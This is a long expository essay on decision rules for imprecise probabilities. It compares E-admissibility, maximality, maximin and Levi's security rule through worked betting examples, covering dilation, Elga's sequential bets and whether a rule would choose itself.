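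The argument supports E-admissibility less than it seems to. If she can randomise, the mixture is one of her options and beats option 5 under every distribution, so maximality rejects option 5 too. Walley proved that the two rules agree whenever all mixtures are available and the admitted set is convex and includes its boundary. If she can't randomise, it is hard to see why a mixture she can't have should count against option 5. Levi thinks that people seldom have all the mixtures available. He points out that if they always did, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options.

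Schervish and colleagues show that the rules can disagree even with mixtures. In their example there are three states, and three options with these utilities:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| f₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| g | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

They choose an admitted set that leaves out part of its boundary, including the distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), under which all three options are worth 0.2. Under every distribution in the set, either f₁ or f₂ beats g, so g is not E-admissible. Yet no fixed mixture of f₁ and f₂ beats g under all of them, so g is still maximal. If the missing distribution is added, g ties for best there and becomes E-admissible, while the maximal options stay the same. Two sets can therefore differ in which options are E-admissible even when every pairwise comparison comes out the same. The practical value of this is doubtful,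 since evidence could hardly establish whether a single boundary point belongs in someone's set.

Schervish and colleagues call a bet favourable if a rule requires the chooser to take it when the only alternative is not to bet. They prove that no finite collection of favourable bets adds up to a certain loss under maximin, maximality or E-admissibility, so the threat of a sure loss can't decide between these rules either.

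### The case for maximality

Seamus Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, prefers maximality because it respects a principle he calls union consistency. Someone who would choose steak from a menu of steak and fish, and also from a menu of steak and chicken, should be willing to choose it from a menu of all three. E-admissibility breaks this principle. Option 5 passes against option 2 alone because it is best when *p* is above 0.4125, and against option 3 alone because it is best when *p* is below 0.35. It fails against both together because no value of *p* meets both conditions.

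Levi answers that the principle suits someone who can rank all her options on one scale, which a person with many admitted distributions can't do. This seems right for option 5. It was best under different distributions in the two smaller choices, so there may be no single distribution under which it is at least as good as both rivals. The steak example is different if the diner likes steak at least as much as the other dishes.

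The security rule creates a second problem, because adding an option the chooser doesn't take can change her choice between two others. When only options 3 and 5 are available, both pass the first test and security favours option 5. If option 2 is added, option 5 fails the first test and she takes option 3. Bradley compares this to a diner who orders chicken, hears that the fish has run out, and switches to steak. E-admissibility alone never does this, because an option that is best under some distribution is still best under it when other options are removed. Bradley therefore considers the complete procedure worse than its first step.

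Bradley does not object to every change of this kind. Suppose one bet pays £10 on heads, another pays £10 on tails, and the coin's bias is unknown. Both are acceptable. If we add a bet that pays £11 on heads and £1 on tails, the first bet is no longer acceptable, because the new one pays more however the coin lands. The second bet remains acceptable. Some theorists require that when two options are both acceptable, adding more options must leave either both acceptable or neither. Bradley thinks this requirement makes sense only if "acceptable" means "equally good", which it doesn't under either rule.

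### Axioms for both rules

A *choice function* takes a menu of options and returns the ones a person may choose. An axiom restricts which choice functions count as rational, and a set of axioms is complete for a rule if only that rule can satisfy it. Bradley credits Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane with complete sets of axioms for maximality in 1995, using axioms about preference, and for E-admissibility in 2010. In 2020 Jasper De Bock gave axioms for both rules in terms of choice functions.

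Of two conditions in Bradley's paper, maximality satisfies only union consistency and E-admissibility satisfies only *mixing*. Mixing requires that an option acceptable on a menu stay acceptable when every random mixture of the menu's options is added. Maximality fails this condition because adding the mixture worth 2.4 makes option 5 unacceptable.

The axioms don't settle the dispute, but they show that it is about whether to accept mixing. Anyone who finds mixing compelling has a reason to use E-admissibility. Bradley finds it odd to judge an option on a short menu by how it would fare on a longer one. But union consistency also lets us draw conclusions about one menu from others, so this can't be his whole objection.

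### Does the rule allow too much?

Both rules can leave a person with a long list of options, including some that almost everyone would reject. Bradley's example uses the two bets on a coin of unknown bias, £1 for heads at the next toss and £1 for ten heads in a row, but adds a penny to the second bet whatever happens. The second bet is then better if the coin always lands tails (a penny against nothing) or always lands heads (£1.01 against £1). Both distributions are admitted, so neither rule excludes the second bet, even though the first is better unless the chance of heads is below about 0.01 or above about 0.999.

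Bradley concludes that these rules identify which options to reject, and that an option is not recommended just because it survives them. A person can accept this and still want more help choosing among the remaining options.

She can rule out more options by shrinking the admitted set. Under either rule, removing distributions can never make a failed option pass. In Troffaes's example, if she has reason to narrow the range to 0.45 to 0.65, only option 3 is E-admissible. A reliability threshold could narrow the set, and it can be combined with the E-admissibility test, although Levi would object to ranking distributions by reliability. In the case of the ten heads, she would only have to drop the most extreme biases.

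She could also compare how much of the set makes each option best. Option 3 is best on about 63% of the range from 0.28 to 0.7, option 2 on 29% and option 1 on 8%. Christoph Jansen, Georg Schollmeyer and Thomas Augustin have proposed measures of this kind that work with any number of states. One is the greatest distance between two distributions under which the option is best. With two states, this is the length of the stretch where the option is best, so it ranks the three options in the same order.

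Distance can be misleading when there are more states. Someone certain of heads every time would support the bet on ten heads, and so would someone certain of tails every time. No two distributions are further apart, so the bet gets the highest possible score, even though the region that supports it is extremely thin. Another of their measures is based on the largest regular shape that fits inside the region, so thin regions score lower.

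Anyone using such a measure also needs a reason to treat equal portions of the set as equally important. Preferring option 3 because it is best across 63% of the range is very close to treating every value of *p* as equally probable, which is the principle of insufficient reason that Levi rejects. If the chooser had grounds for weighting the distributions that way, she could average them and maximise expected utility. With equal weights, the average probability of heads is 0.49, and option 3 is also best at that value.

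## When the safe option is best under no admitted distribution

In Troffaes's example, maximin expected utility selects option 5 and E-admissibility rejects it. Gärdenfors and Sahlin had already used a similar case against Levi in 1982. They thought the option Levi's test rejects was the sensible one.

### Two bets and a refusal

Put in terms of a tennis match, their case lets Miss Julie choose only one of three options: bet against a player (a₁), bet on the same player (a₂), or refuse both bets (a₃). She admits every probability from 0.4 to 0.6 that the player wins.

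| Option | Player wins | Player loses | Expected utility at 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −10 | 12 | 3.2 | 1 | −1.2 |
| a₂ | 11 | −9 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest expected utilities of a₁, a₂ and a₃ are −1.2, −1 and 0, so maximin selects a₃, which is to refuse both bets. But a₁ has a positive expected utility whenever the probability of a win is below about 0.545, and a₂ has one whenever that probability is above 0.45. At least one bet is therefore better than refusing at every admitted probability, so a₃ is not E-admissible. Both bets are E-admissible, and Levi's security rule picks a₂ because its worst outcome is −9, compared with −10 for a₁.

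The rules would still disagree if refusing paid a small fixed amount. Maximin selects a₃ for any amount above −1, and E-admissibility rejects it for any amount below 1. At 1, a₃ ties with the two bets when the probability is 0.5, so it is E-admissible, and the security rule selects it because it cannot lose. Levi's procedure therefore goes from rejecting a₃ to selecting it when the payment rises from 0.99 to 1. Maximin has no such jump, because it switches at −1, where a₂ and a₃ have the same lowest expected utility and Miss Julie is indifferent between them.

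Levi answered with a similar case in which Miss Julie admits every probability from 0 to 1 that the player will win. One bet gains 55 if the player wins and loses 45 otherwise. A second loses 46 if the player wins and gains 54 otherwise. If the chance of a win is *p*, the bets are worth 100*p* − 45 and 54 − 100*p*, and the better one is always worth at least 4.5. So if she knew the chance, she would take one of the bets, whatever the chance was. Gärdenfors and Sahlin had called refusing "intuitively the best option" in their own version. Levi finds this very hard to sustain for an option that is not best under any possible chance.

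An option can be sensible even if nobody who knew all the facts would choose it. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient has one of two diseases. One drug is worth 10 against the first disease and −10 against the second, another drug has the reverse values, and a mild drug is worth 6 against both. A doctor who knew which disease the patient had would never prescribe the mild drug. But if the two diseases are equally probable, the mild drug is the best choice, because its expected value is 6 and that of each other drug is 0.

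Levi's case is different because Miss Julie is uncertain about a chance. However she spreads her confidence over the chances from 0.4 to 0.6, the average chance also lies in that range, where at least one of the bets always has an expected value of at least 1. So no opinion about the chances can make a₃ the best choice. Gärdenfors and Sahlin can defend choosing a₃ only for someone who has no such opinion and sees no reason to act as if she had one.

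### Is either rule too gloomy or too hopeful?

Gärdenfors and Sahlin called Levi's approach "unrealistically optimistic" and worried that their own might look too averse to risk. They answered that the decision maker has already taken a risk by dropping unreliable distributions. Levi points out that this answer doesn't help in his version of the case, where Miss Julie has dropped none.

He also denies that refusing is pessimistic. A pessimist believes that things will probably go badly and acts on that belief. For someone who can choose freely between a₁ and a₂, the worst admitted probability is 0.5, where neither bet is worth more than 1. A pessimist who adopted 0.5 would still bet, so she would need some other reason to refuse.

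Levi says that Miss Julie uses his security rule only after her opinions about probability have ruled out all the options they can. If she then picks a₂ because its worst outcome is less bad, she isn't predicting that outcome. This seems right, and it means that the charge of optimism is also mistaken. She takes a₂ because, at every admitted probability, some bet is the best choice, and she can believe this without expecting to win.

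### Taking a bet off the menu

Now suppose the bookmaker withdraws a₁, the bet against the player. Betting on the player is still best when the probability of a win is above 0.45, and refusing is best when it is below, so a₂ and a₃ are both E-admissible. The security rule picks a₃. Miss Julie therefore bets on the player when a₁ is available and refuses to bet when it isn't, even though she wouldn't choose a₁ if she could.

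Her choices violate what the economist Amartya Sen called *property α*, which requires an acceptable option to stay acceptable when other options are removed from the menu. (Levi stated the condition backwards in 1982 but correctly in 1999.) Gärdenfors and Sahlin considered this violation a strong objection to Levi's theory. Maximin always satisfies property α because it gives each option a score that doesn't depend on what else is available.

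With all three options available, a₁ has the highest expected payoff under her admitted probabilities below 0.5 and a₂ has the highest under those above 0.5, so a₃ is never the best option. Once a₁ is removed, a₃ becomes the best option under the probabilities below 0.45, because a₂ is expected to lose money there. That is a good reason for a₃ to become a candidate. Yet it is strange that her choice between a₂ and a₃ reverses when their ranking under each probability has stayed the same.

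Levi replies that choosing a₂ does not show that Miss Julie ranks it above a₃. She has no such ranking on either menu, because the admitted distributions rank the options differently. He accepts that property α would be compelling if "acceptable" meant "best", and accuses Gärdenfors and Sahlin of assuming that it does.

Critics such as Bradley blame the security rule for this problem, but replacing it with another second step would not be enough. Suppose Miss Julie would refuse each of the bets a₁ and a₂ if it were the only one on offer. If she accepts E-admissibility, she has to take one of them when both are on offer, even though she would have refused it on its own. She must give up E-admissibility, property α or her caution about single bets. That caution led her away from a single distribution, so Levi is right to give up property α if he wants to keep E-admissibility.

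A practical drawback remains, because a bookmaker who wants Miss Julie to take a₂ can get her to do so by adding a₁ to the menu, without expecting anyone to choose a₁. The bookmaker must stop her from taking both bets, since together they pay her 1 if the player wins and 3 if the player loses. Even then, she may be able to toss a coin to choose between them.

### Tossing a coin

The American philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld gives a cleaner example. Option A pays 1 if the player wins, and option B pays 1 if the player loses. Each pays nothing otherwise. Option C pays 0.4 for certain. The probability of a win, *p*, lies anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. A and B each have a lowest expected utility of 0.25, so maximin selects C. But at every value of *p*, either A or B has an expected utility of at least 0.5, so C is not E-admissible.

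Suppose Miss Julie can toss a fair coin and take A if it lands heads and B if it lands tails. Her expected utility is then

$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p)=\tfrac12$$

whatever *p* is. The coin toss beats C under every admitted distribution, so maximin now selects the toss. It also passes Levi's test, because it ties with A and B when *p* is 0.5. If Miss Julie measures security by lowest expected utility, Levi's full procedure selects the toss too. If she looks only at the final prizes, A, B and the toss can all leave her with nothing, so she may take any of them.

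A coin also works in the other cases. Tossing a fair coin to choose between a₁ and a₂ has an expected value between 0.9 and 1.1, and picking a₁ with probability 10/21 makes it exactly 1. In Levi's tennis case, a fair coin guarantees an expected value of 4.5.

These examples follow from a theorem of Abraham Wald's. Let *v* be the highest value that any option or mixture of options can guarantee. Under Wald's conditions, there is an admitted distribution under which no option or mixture is worth more than *v*. The maximin choice is worth at least *v* under every admitted distribution, so nothing beats it under this one, which makes it E-admissible. In Seidenfeld's case, *v* is 0.5 and the distribution is *p* = 0.5.

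The theorem requires every mixture of the options to be available, through a device whose chances are known and independent of the match. Miss Julie must judge a mixture by its expected utility before the device selects an option, and stick to the result. The admitted set must be convex and include its boundary. The menu must also include its limits. *Coherent choice functions under uncertainty* gives the example of a menu that contains every sure amount below 1 but not 1 itself, so that no option is best.

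Levi doubts that people can usually meet these conditions. It is easy to toss a coin before most decisions, but harder to stick to the result. Once the coin has landed heads, Miss Julie holds A, whose lowest expected utility is 0.25, and by the maximin rule she would rather swap it for C. Levi also sees no reason why everyone should judge the security of a coin toss by its average value when it may leave them with nothing.

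### Admitted sets with gaps

The coin toss does not remove the conflict if the admitted set isn't convex. Suppose Miss Julie admits the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 but nothing in between. Under each of them, either A or B is worth 0.75 and the coin toss is worth only 0.5, so the coin toss fails Levi's test. Maximin still selects it, because leaving out the probabilities in between doesn't change any option's lowest expected utility.

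The gap matters for sure payments too. If C pays 0.6, it is best whenever *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. C therefore passes if she admits the whole range, and the security rule selects it. If she admits only the two end points, C fails. Levi requires convex sets, so his theory permits more safe options than the same test would without convexity.

The gap can be detected only by offering Miss Julie at least three options at once. If one option is better than another at both 0.25 and 0.75, it is also better everywhere in between, so the two sets always give the same result for a pair.

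A gap in the admitted set can seem natural, as in match C, where the first player's chance of winning may be 0.02 or 0.98 but is surely not 0.5. Levi says that Gärdenfors and Sahlin were right not to require convexity as long as they treat distributions as hypotheses that may be true. On his own view, only the possible chances have a gap. If Miss Julie is undecided about how to divide her confidence between 0.02 and 0.98, her credal probability of a win can be anything between the two.

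Seidenfeld and his colleagues Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane do not require convexity, and their position is strongest when utilities are uncertain as well. Suppose a collector can choose between a sure payment worth 1 and a ticket that wins a painting if it rains. In one frame of mind, she thinks rain has a probability of 0.9 and values the painting at 1. In another, she thinks rain has a probability of 0.1 and values the painting at 9. The ticket is worth 0.9 in both cases, so she prefers the payment. But if she averages the probabilities and averages the utilities, rain has a probability of 0.5 and the painting is worth 5. The ticket is then worth 2.5, so she would choose it over the payment even though she rejects it in both frames of mind.

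*Coherent choice functions under uncertainty* develops a theory that agrees with E-admissibility when the chooser pairs every member of a convex set of probabilities with every member of a convex set of utilities. The collector's case shows why someone might want to allow other sets. If she admits only her two frames of mind, the ticket correctly fails the test. Levi mentions a general result that if two outlooks differ in both probabilities and utilities, and a person's firm preferences are exactly the ones the outlooks share, no set that includes all the pairings can represent her.

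Averaging only the probabilities is less risky, because when two distributions both favour one option over another and the utilities are fixed, every average of them does too. Miss Julie's utilities are fixed in Seidenfeld's case, so the collector's problem gives her no reason to exclude probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75. She might have another reason to exclude them if she wants to keep a judgment of independence that averaging would destroy.

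### Counting risk as part of the outcome

Weirich thinks refusing can be reasonable, and he defends it without maximin. He uses Good's rule, which is the E-admissibility test with no security rule after it. As he did for Ellsberg's urn, he treats a dislike of poorly supported probabilities as lowering the utility of every outcome of a bet.

Suppose the dislike takes *r* off every outcome of a₁ and a₂. At a probability of 0.5, each bet is worth 1 − *r*, so refusing (a₃) becomes acceptable once *r* reaches 1. If *r* is between 1 and 3.2, she may refuse, but at least one bet is also acceptable. If *r* is above 3.2, refusing is better than both bets at every admitted probability, so she must refuse.

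Two examples that Levi used for another purpose show the same effect. In the first, two opposite bets each win 55 or lose 45, and refusing both is never best. The second differs only in that every outcome of the bets is worth 10 less, so each wins 45 or loses 55. Refusing is then best when the probability of winning either bet is between 0.45 and 0.55.

Good's rule also satisfies property α, because it has no second step that could reverse the choice. Weirich thinks a second step would be a mistake. He argues that any reason to pass over an option is a reason to prefer another, so that reason should already have affected the utilities.

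This is a good challenge to Levi. His Miss Julie cares enough about security to choose a₂ over a₁ when their worst outcomes differ by 1, but she ignores it when refusing would spare her a possible loss of 9. Levi can say that security is a secondary value for her, which matters only when expected utility doesn't settle the choice. People can have such priorities, but someone who simply dislikes risk would probably weigh security from the start.

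One objection is that Weirich counts risk twice, because economists already explain caution by the fact that extra money adds less utility as people get richer. He replies that valuing extra money less is not the same as disliking uncertainty. If Miss Julie has both attitudes, expected utility would be a poor guide to what she should choose if it left out her dislike of uncertainty.

There is also a threat of circularity, because the utility of an outcome depends on the risk, and the size of the risk depends on how bad the outcomes are. Weirich thinks the two usually settle at stable values. Suppose Miss Julie's penalty for a₁ is a tenth of its worst loss. The worst loss is 10, so the penalty starts at 1, but this makes the worst loss 11 and the penalty 1.1. The penalty keeps growing by smaller and smaller steps toward about 1.11. If it were equal to the whole of the worst loss, the values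 would never settle. When the values cycle, Weirich would admit every assignment of probabilities and utilities in the cycle and apply Good's rule to them all.

Someone might also object that each admitted distribution is exact, so the penalty for inexact probabilities should disappear when she calculates with one. Weirich answers that she uses the distribution only to see which options it supports. She is still unsure of the probabilities as she calculates, and still dislikes being unsure.

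He concedes that this makes expected utility harder to apply, since Miss Julie has to put a value on much more than money, but he accepts the difficulty for the sake of a sound foundation. His account still constrains her other choices. If she must refuse both bets because *r* is above 3.2, she should also refuse any similarly risky bet worth between 1 and 3 before the penalty. Under maximin she should accept such a bet, because its lowest expected utility is above 0.

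### What people choose

Levi offered his theory partly to defend people who make Ellsberg's usual choices. Under Savage's *sure-thing principle*, if two options have the same result in some state, that result should not affect the choice between them. In Ellsberg's problem, a yellow marble gives the same result for both bets in each pair, so someone who prefers red to blue and "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" violates the principle. Levi replies that these people need not have a preference in either pair. Both bets in each pair pass his first test, and people then choose by security.

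Patrick Maher (1989), in *Levi on the Allais and Ellsberg Paradoxes*, disputed Levi's treatment of these choices and of Maurice Allais's related puzzle, in which the probabilities are known. Levi (1989) defended his treatment in *Reply to Maher*. The debate then turned to whether the theory describes real choices, which Maher and Kashima (1991) studied experimentally in *On The Descriptive Adequacy of Levi's Decision Theory*. Levi had also tried to explain *preference reversals*, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. According to Angner (2002), in *Levi's account of preference reversals*, someone who follows the theory can behave this way, but the evidence appears to count against Levi's specific explanation.

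Levi's theory and maximin both allow the usual choices from Ellsberg's pairs, but a menu of three options can separate them. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) used an urn with 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and another with 100 green or yellow balls in an unknown mix. A bet on white wins 49% of the time. The better of the bets on green and yellow wins at least 50% of the time, so white, like Seidenfeld's option C, is best under no distribution. Yet the subjects chose much as Ellsberg's did, which counts against Levi's test as a description of how people choose. It also counts against maximin if the subjects could toss a coin to choose between green and yellow and thought of doing so.

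Many people may not think of randomizing. Experimenters often ask for several choices and pay for one of them at random, which in effect tosses a coin for the subjects. *Randomize at your own Risk* reports that about half of the subjects who avoided ambiguity treated all their choices as a single problem, and so could benefit from this, while the other half considered each choice separately.

The usual choices may also reflect a dislike of unknown urns that neither theory would endorse. An unknown urn can be at least as good as a known one, for instance in a bet that two balls drawn with replacement will match in colour. If a share *p* of the balls is red and the rest are blue, the chance of a match is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one half, the chance with an evenly split urn. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, an experiment with 708 Americans, 55% preferred a bet with known odds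 to an ambiguous bet that always gave a larger probability of winning. Maximin can't justify this preference, since the ambiguous bet has the higher minimum expected utility. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's appeal to intuition is weak evidence for a₃, because the same intuition leads many people to avoid an unknown urn even when it can't lower their chance of winning.

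## Check the rule over a series of decisions

Intuitions about a single decision do not settle whether Miss Julie should refuse both bets. We can also test each rule by applying it to a series of decisions and comparing the outcomes. Seidenfeld did this by adding a second step to his example of the two tickets, in which maximin ranks a sure 0.4 above either ticket.

### Paying more to avoid seeing a coin

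Ticket A pays 1 if the player wins, and ticket B pays 1 if the player loses. Miss Julie admits every probability of a win from 0.25 to 0.75. A bookmaker is about to toss a fair coin. She can pay 0.40 before the toss and get A on heads or B on tails. Or she can wait until she has seen the result, then buy either ticket for 0.35 or take 0.05 in cash.

She works backwards, starting with the case where she has waited and the coin has landed heads. The coin has no bearing on the match, so she still admits 0.25 to 0.75, and each ticket has a lowest expected utility of 0.25. At a price of 0.35, buying either one is worth −0.10 by the maximin rule, so she would take the cash. She would do the same after tails, so waiting is worth 0.05. If she buys now, she has a 50% chance of getting the winning ticket however strong the player is, so the purchase is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10. That is more than waiting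 is worth, so she buys now.

| Plan | Lowest expected gain |
|---|---|
| Buy now for 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Wait, then take the cash | 0.05 |
| Wait, then buy A whatever the coin shows | −0.10 |
| Wait, then buy A after heads and B after tails | 0.15 |

The last plan gets her the same ticket as buying now, for 0.05 less. She knows this, but she also knows she wouldn't carry the plan out. So she pays an extra 0.05 to commit herself before the coin lands, although waiting to see the result would have cost her nothing.

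E-admissibility handles the case better. Once the coin has landed, at least one of the tickets is worth 0.5 or more at every admitted probability, which is a gain of at least 0.15. The cash is therefore not the best option under any admitted distribution, and she will buy a ticket. If she counts the last plan in the table as available, she has to wait, because that plan beats buying now by 0.05 under every distribution.

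That "if" matters because both tickets are E-admissible after the toss, and the rule doesn't require her to buy the one that matches the coin. Suppose she knows that she will always back the player to win. Waiting is then worth *p* − 0.35, which is less than 0.10 whenever *p* is below 0.45, so buying now is best under some admitted distributions. E-admissibility therefore permits buying now, and maximin requires it.

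The maximin result also depends on knowing that the coin is fair. Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, let the chance of heads lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5. The ticket that the coin picks could then win as little as 45% of the time, so buying now is worth 0.05, the same as waiting for the cash.

### Which axiom each rule gives up

Seidenfeld traces the trouble to two requirements of expected utility theory. *Ordering* requires a person to rank all her options from best to worst, with ties allowed. *Independence* requires that if she prefers one option to another, mixing each with any third option in the same proportion does not change her preference. Maximin satisfies ordering because it gives every option a single score, but it violates independence.

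Maximin violates independence in the ticket example. Let C be the sure 0.4, which Miss Julie prefers to A and also to B. If half of C is replaced with A, the mixture has a lowest expected utility of 0.125 + 0.2 = 0.325, so she likes it less than C, as independence requires. If the other half is then replaced with B, independence requires her to like the result even less, because she prefers C to B. But the result is a coin toss between A and B, which she values at 0.5. B pays in exactly the state where A doesn't, so holding a chance of each raises the lowest expected utility.

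E-admissibility violates ordering rather than independence. When only A and C are on offer, both pass. Both still pass if we add 0.01 to either one, so she doesn't prefer one to the other or count them as equally good. E-admissibility satisfies independence because it applies the admitted distributions one at a time, and each satisfies independence on its own.

Although a maximin chooser gives up independence, a bookmaker cannot use a single set of bets to make her lose money in every state. Seidenfeld's proof assumes that she accepts several bets at once because each has a lowest expected utility above 0. Each bet then has a positive expected utility under any admitted distribution, so their sum does too. A package that loses money in every state has a negative expected utility under every distribution, so she cannot have accepted such a package. The proof covers only bets that she accepts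 together, on the same information. It does not rule out her overpaying for a ticket because she distrusts her later choices.

### When free evidence looks harmful

Someone with a single distribution never has a reason to pay to avoid evidence before a decision. She can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway, and sometimes it will lead her to something better. I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect, and teaching notes from a society for research on imprecise probability, SIPTA's *Conditional probabilities and the value of information* (2022), derive the result in a few lines. If *X* is what she will learn, then

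$$\max_a E[u(a)]\;\le\;E\Bigl[\max_a E[u(a)\mid X]\Bigr]$$

The left side is the value of choosing now, and the right side is the value of learning *X* and then choosing. The difference is the most she should pay for the evidence.

The fruit grower puts the probability of frost at 0.3. At that probability, covering the trees is worth 6 and leaving them bare is worth 7. If she can first hear a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is frost, it will predict frost on 38% of nights, and she will then cover the trees for 6. On the other 62% she will leave them bare, which is then worth about 9.03. The average is 7.88, compared with 7 without the forecast, so the forecast is worth 0.88 to her.

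This reasoning assumes she will choose tomorrow with the same distribution she uses to value the evidence today, which a maximin chooser doesn't do. After heads, she judges ticket A by the probability that makes a win least likely, and after tails, she judges B by the one that makes a win most likely. Before the toss, though, she judges the whole plan by one probability at a time.

Evidence can also widen the range of Miss Julie's probabilities, an effect known as *dilation*. Suppose she can bet on a fair coin that has already been tossed, winning 30 on heads or losing 20 on tails. The bet has an expected value of 5. A friend knows how the coin landed and who won match B. Miss Julie admits every probability from 0.25 to 0.75 that the first player won. The friend offers to tell her only whether the results "agree", meaning heads and a win for the first player, or tails and a loss.

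The two results agree with a probability of 50%, whatever the player's chance *p* of winning. If she learns that they agree, the coin landed heads exactly when the player won, so her probability of heads becomes *p*, which ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. If she learns that they disagree, it becomes 1 − *p*, which covers the same range. Either way, the lowest expected utility of betting on the coin is now −7.5, so she declines. A maximin chooser who foresees this would give up almost 5 units of utility to stop her friend from speaking. Yet if she used any one admitted distribution alone, listening would not lower her expected utility. At *p* = 0.25, for instance, she would bet only after hearing that the results disagree, which would raise her expected utility from 5 to 8.75.

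E-admissibility can go wrong here too. Once the friend has spoken, betting and declining are both E-admissible. If Miss Julie expects to decline, E-admissibility requires her to bet before the friend can say anything, but if she expects to bet anyway, listening does her no harm. Levi's security rule selects declining, because she can't lose anything by declining. Since she knows she will decline after listening, her only E-admissible option is to bet without listening.

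So the value of free evidence favors E-admissibility less than the tickets suggested. Bradley and Steele (2015) show in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that Good's theorem does not hold for imprecise probabilities under the plausible decision rules available. They add that the analysis depends heavily on how one thinks people should approach a sequence of decisions.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) used two successive bets to argue that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. The first bet loses 10 if one player wins and gains 15 if that player loses. The second, which the bookmaker offers straight afterwards, gains 15 if the same player wins and loses 10 if the player loses. Anyone who takes both gains 5 for certain. Miss Julie knows from the start that she will get both offers, and her opinion of the match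 doesn't change in between. Elga holds that no perfectly rational person would refuse both.

Someone with a single probability *p* of a win never refuses both bets. The first is worth 15 − 25*p* and the second 25*p* − 10, so such a person refuses the first only if *p* is at least 0.6 and the second only if *p* is at most 0.4. But suppose Miss Julie admits every probability from 0.2 to 0.8. Each bet on its own then has an expected utility somewhere between −5 and 10. Maximin requires her to refuse each of them, and E-admissibility permits it. If she refuses both, she gets nothing, whereas accepting both would have given her 5.

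Jake Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that someone who knows the second offer is coming shouldn't judge the first bet alone. If Miss Julie has taken the first bet, adding the second guarantees her 5, whereas keeping only the first has an expected utility that may be as low as −5, so by maximin she adds the second. If she has refused the first, the expected utility of the second may also be as low as −5, so she refuses that too and ends with 0. She can foresee both results, so she takes the first bet and then the second. Chandler proves that a maximin chooser takes at least one of the bets, whatever range of probabilities she admits. The proof assumes that she will remember her first choice, and that she is certain at the outset what her opinions are, that they won't change and that she will choose rationally later.

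Foresight helps E-admissibility less. Suppose Miss Julie thinks she is 50% likely to take the second bet, whatever she does about the first. At *p* = 0.8, taking the first bet then lowers her expected payoff by 5, so she may refuse it. She may then refuse the second too, because the second bet is worth −5 at *p* = 0.2. Chandler proves the point with a set containing only the probabilities 0 and 1. His printed figures, 10 for taking the first bet and −5 for refusing it, are for the distribution that favors taking it. The other distribution gives −2.5 for taking it and 7.5 for refusing it, so his conclusion still holds.

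Levi's security rule helps Miss Julie this time. If she has taken the first bet, the rule has her take the second too, since the pair can't lose. If she has refused the first, it has her refuse the second. Like a maximin chooser, she foresees that taking the first bet will leave her with 5 and refusing it will leave her with 0, so she takes it.

All this depends on her knowing about the second offer. If it came as a surprise, a maximin chooser would refuse both bets, while someone with a single distribution would still take at least one. Refusing both is hard to call irrational, because she had no reason to expect a second bet when she refused the first, and after that she could do nothing to guarantee herself 5.

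Chandler also finds little support for Elga's principle. It doesn't follow from the rule against choosing an option when another is better in every state, because Miss Julie decides on one bet first and the other later, and never chooses between "both bets" and "neither bet". In a passage Chandler quotes, Elga admitted that he had no further argument and could only ask readers to imagine someone refusing both bets.

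In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele also find Elga's assumptions too strong and argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sahlin and Weirich have also defended maximin against Elga.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, lists several other defences. One, which he credits to Seidenfeld, is that E-admissibility only permits Miss Julie to give up the sure gain, which is less worrying than requiring her to. This seems right, although she still needs a way to make sure she doesn't. Another defence treats her earlier and later selves almost as different people, each of whom may choose reasonably even if they do badly as a group.

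### Would the rule choose itself?

Elga's argument is narrower than its conclusion suggests. As Pettigrew (2023) points out in *On choosing how to choose*, such examples show a rule doing badly in one series of decisions, and the rule might make up for this in others.

Refusing every bet can be the best plan under maximin, even when accepting them all might guarantee a gain. Suppose Miss Julie admits probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75 that a player will win, and expects to be offered two bets, each of which gains 2 or loses 1. The first is on the player to win. The second has a 90% chance of being the same bet again and a 10% chance of being on that player to lose. If she compares whole plans by maximin and doesn't randomise, she will refuse both bets, because that is worth 0 and every other plan has a negative lowest expected utility. She gives up a sure gain of 1 if the bets turn out to be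 opposite, but avoids doubling a risky bet in the more likely case that the first is repeated.

Pettigrew proposes using the rule itself to weigh its good and bad results. Suppose Miss Julie doesn't know which decision she will face and must leave a broker instructions that name her pick from each possible menu. She can treat each full set of instructions as an option and apply her decision rule to choose among them. The rule passes the test if it then allows the picks she would make by following it directly.

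*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) proves that expected utility with a single distribution always passes this check. It also uses Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow, to show that maximin can fail. The uncertain bet on each menu now comes with an extra £1.

| Menu | Option | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bet on red | 10 | 0 | 0 |
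| First | Bet on blue, plus 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Second | Bet on "blue or yellow" | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | Bet on "red or yellow", plus 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

Under maximin, Miss Julie bets on red if she gets the first menu and on "blue or yellow" if she gets the second. Suppose each menu has a 50% probability. Instructions to make these picks are worth 5 whichever colour comes up, because the broker is equally likely to hold a bet that pays 10 or one that pays 0. Instructions to make the opposite picks are worth 6 whichever colour comes up. So if she applies maximin to the instructions, she chooses the opposite of what she would pick by applying it to each menu separately.

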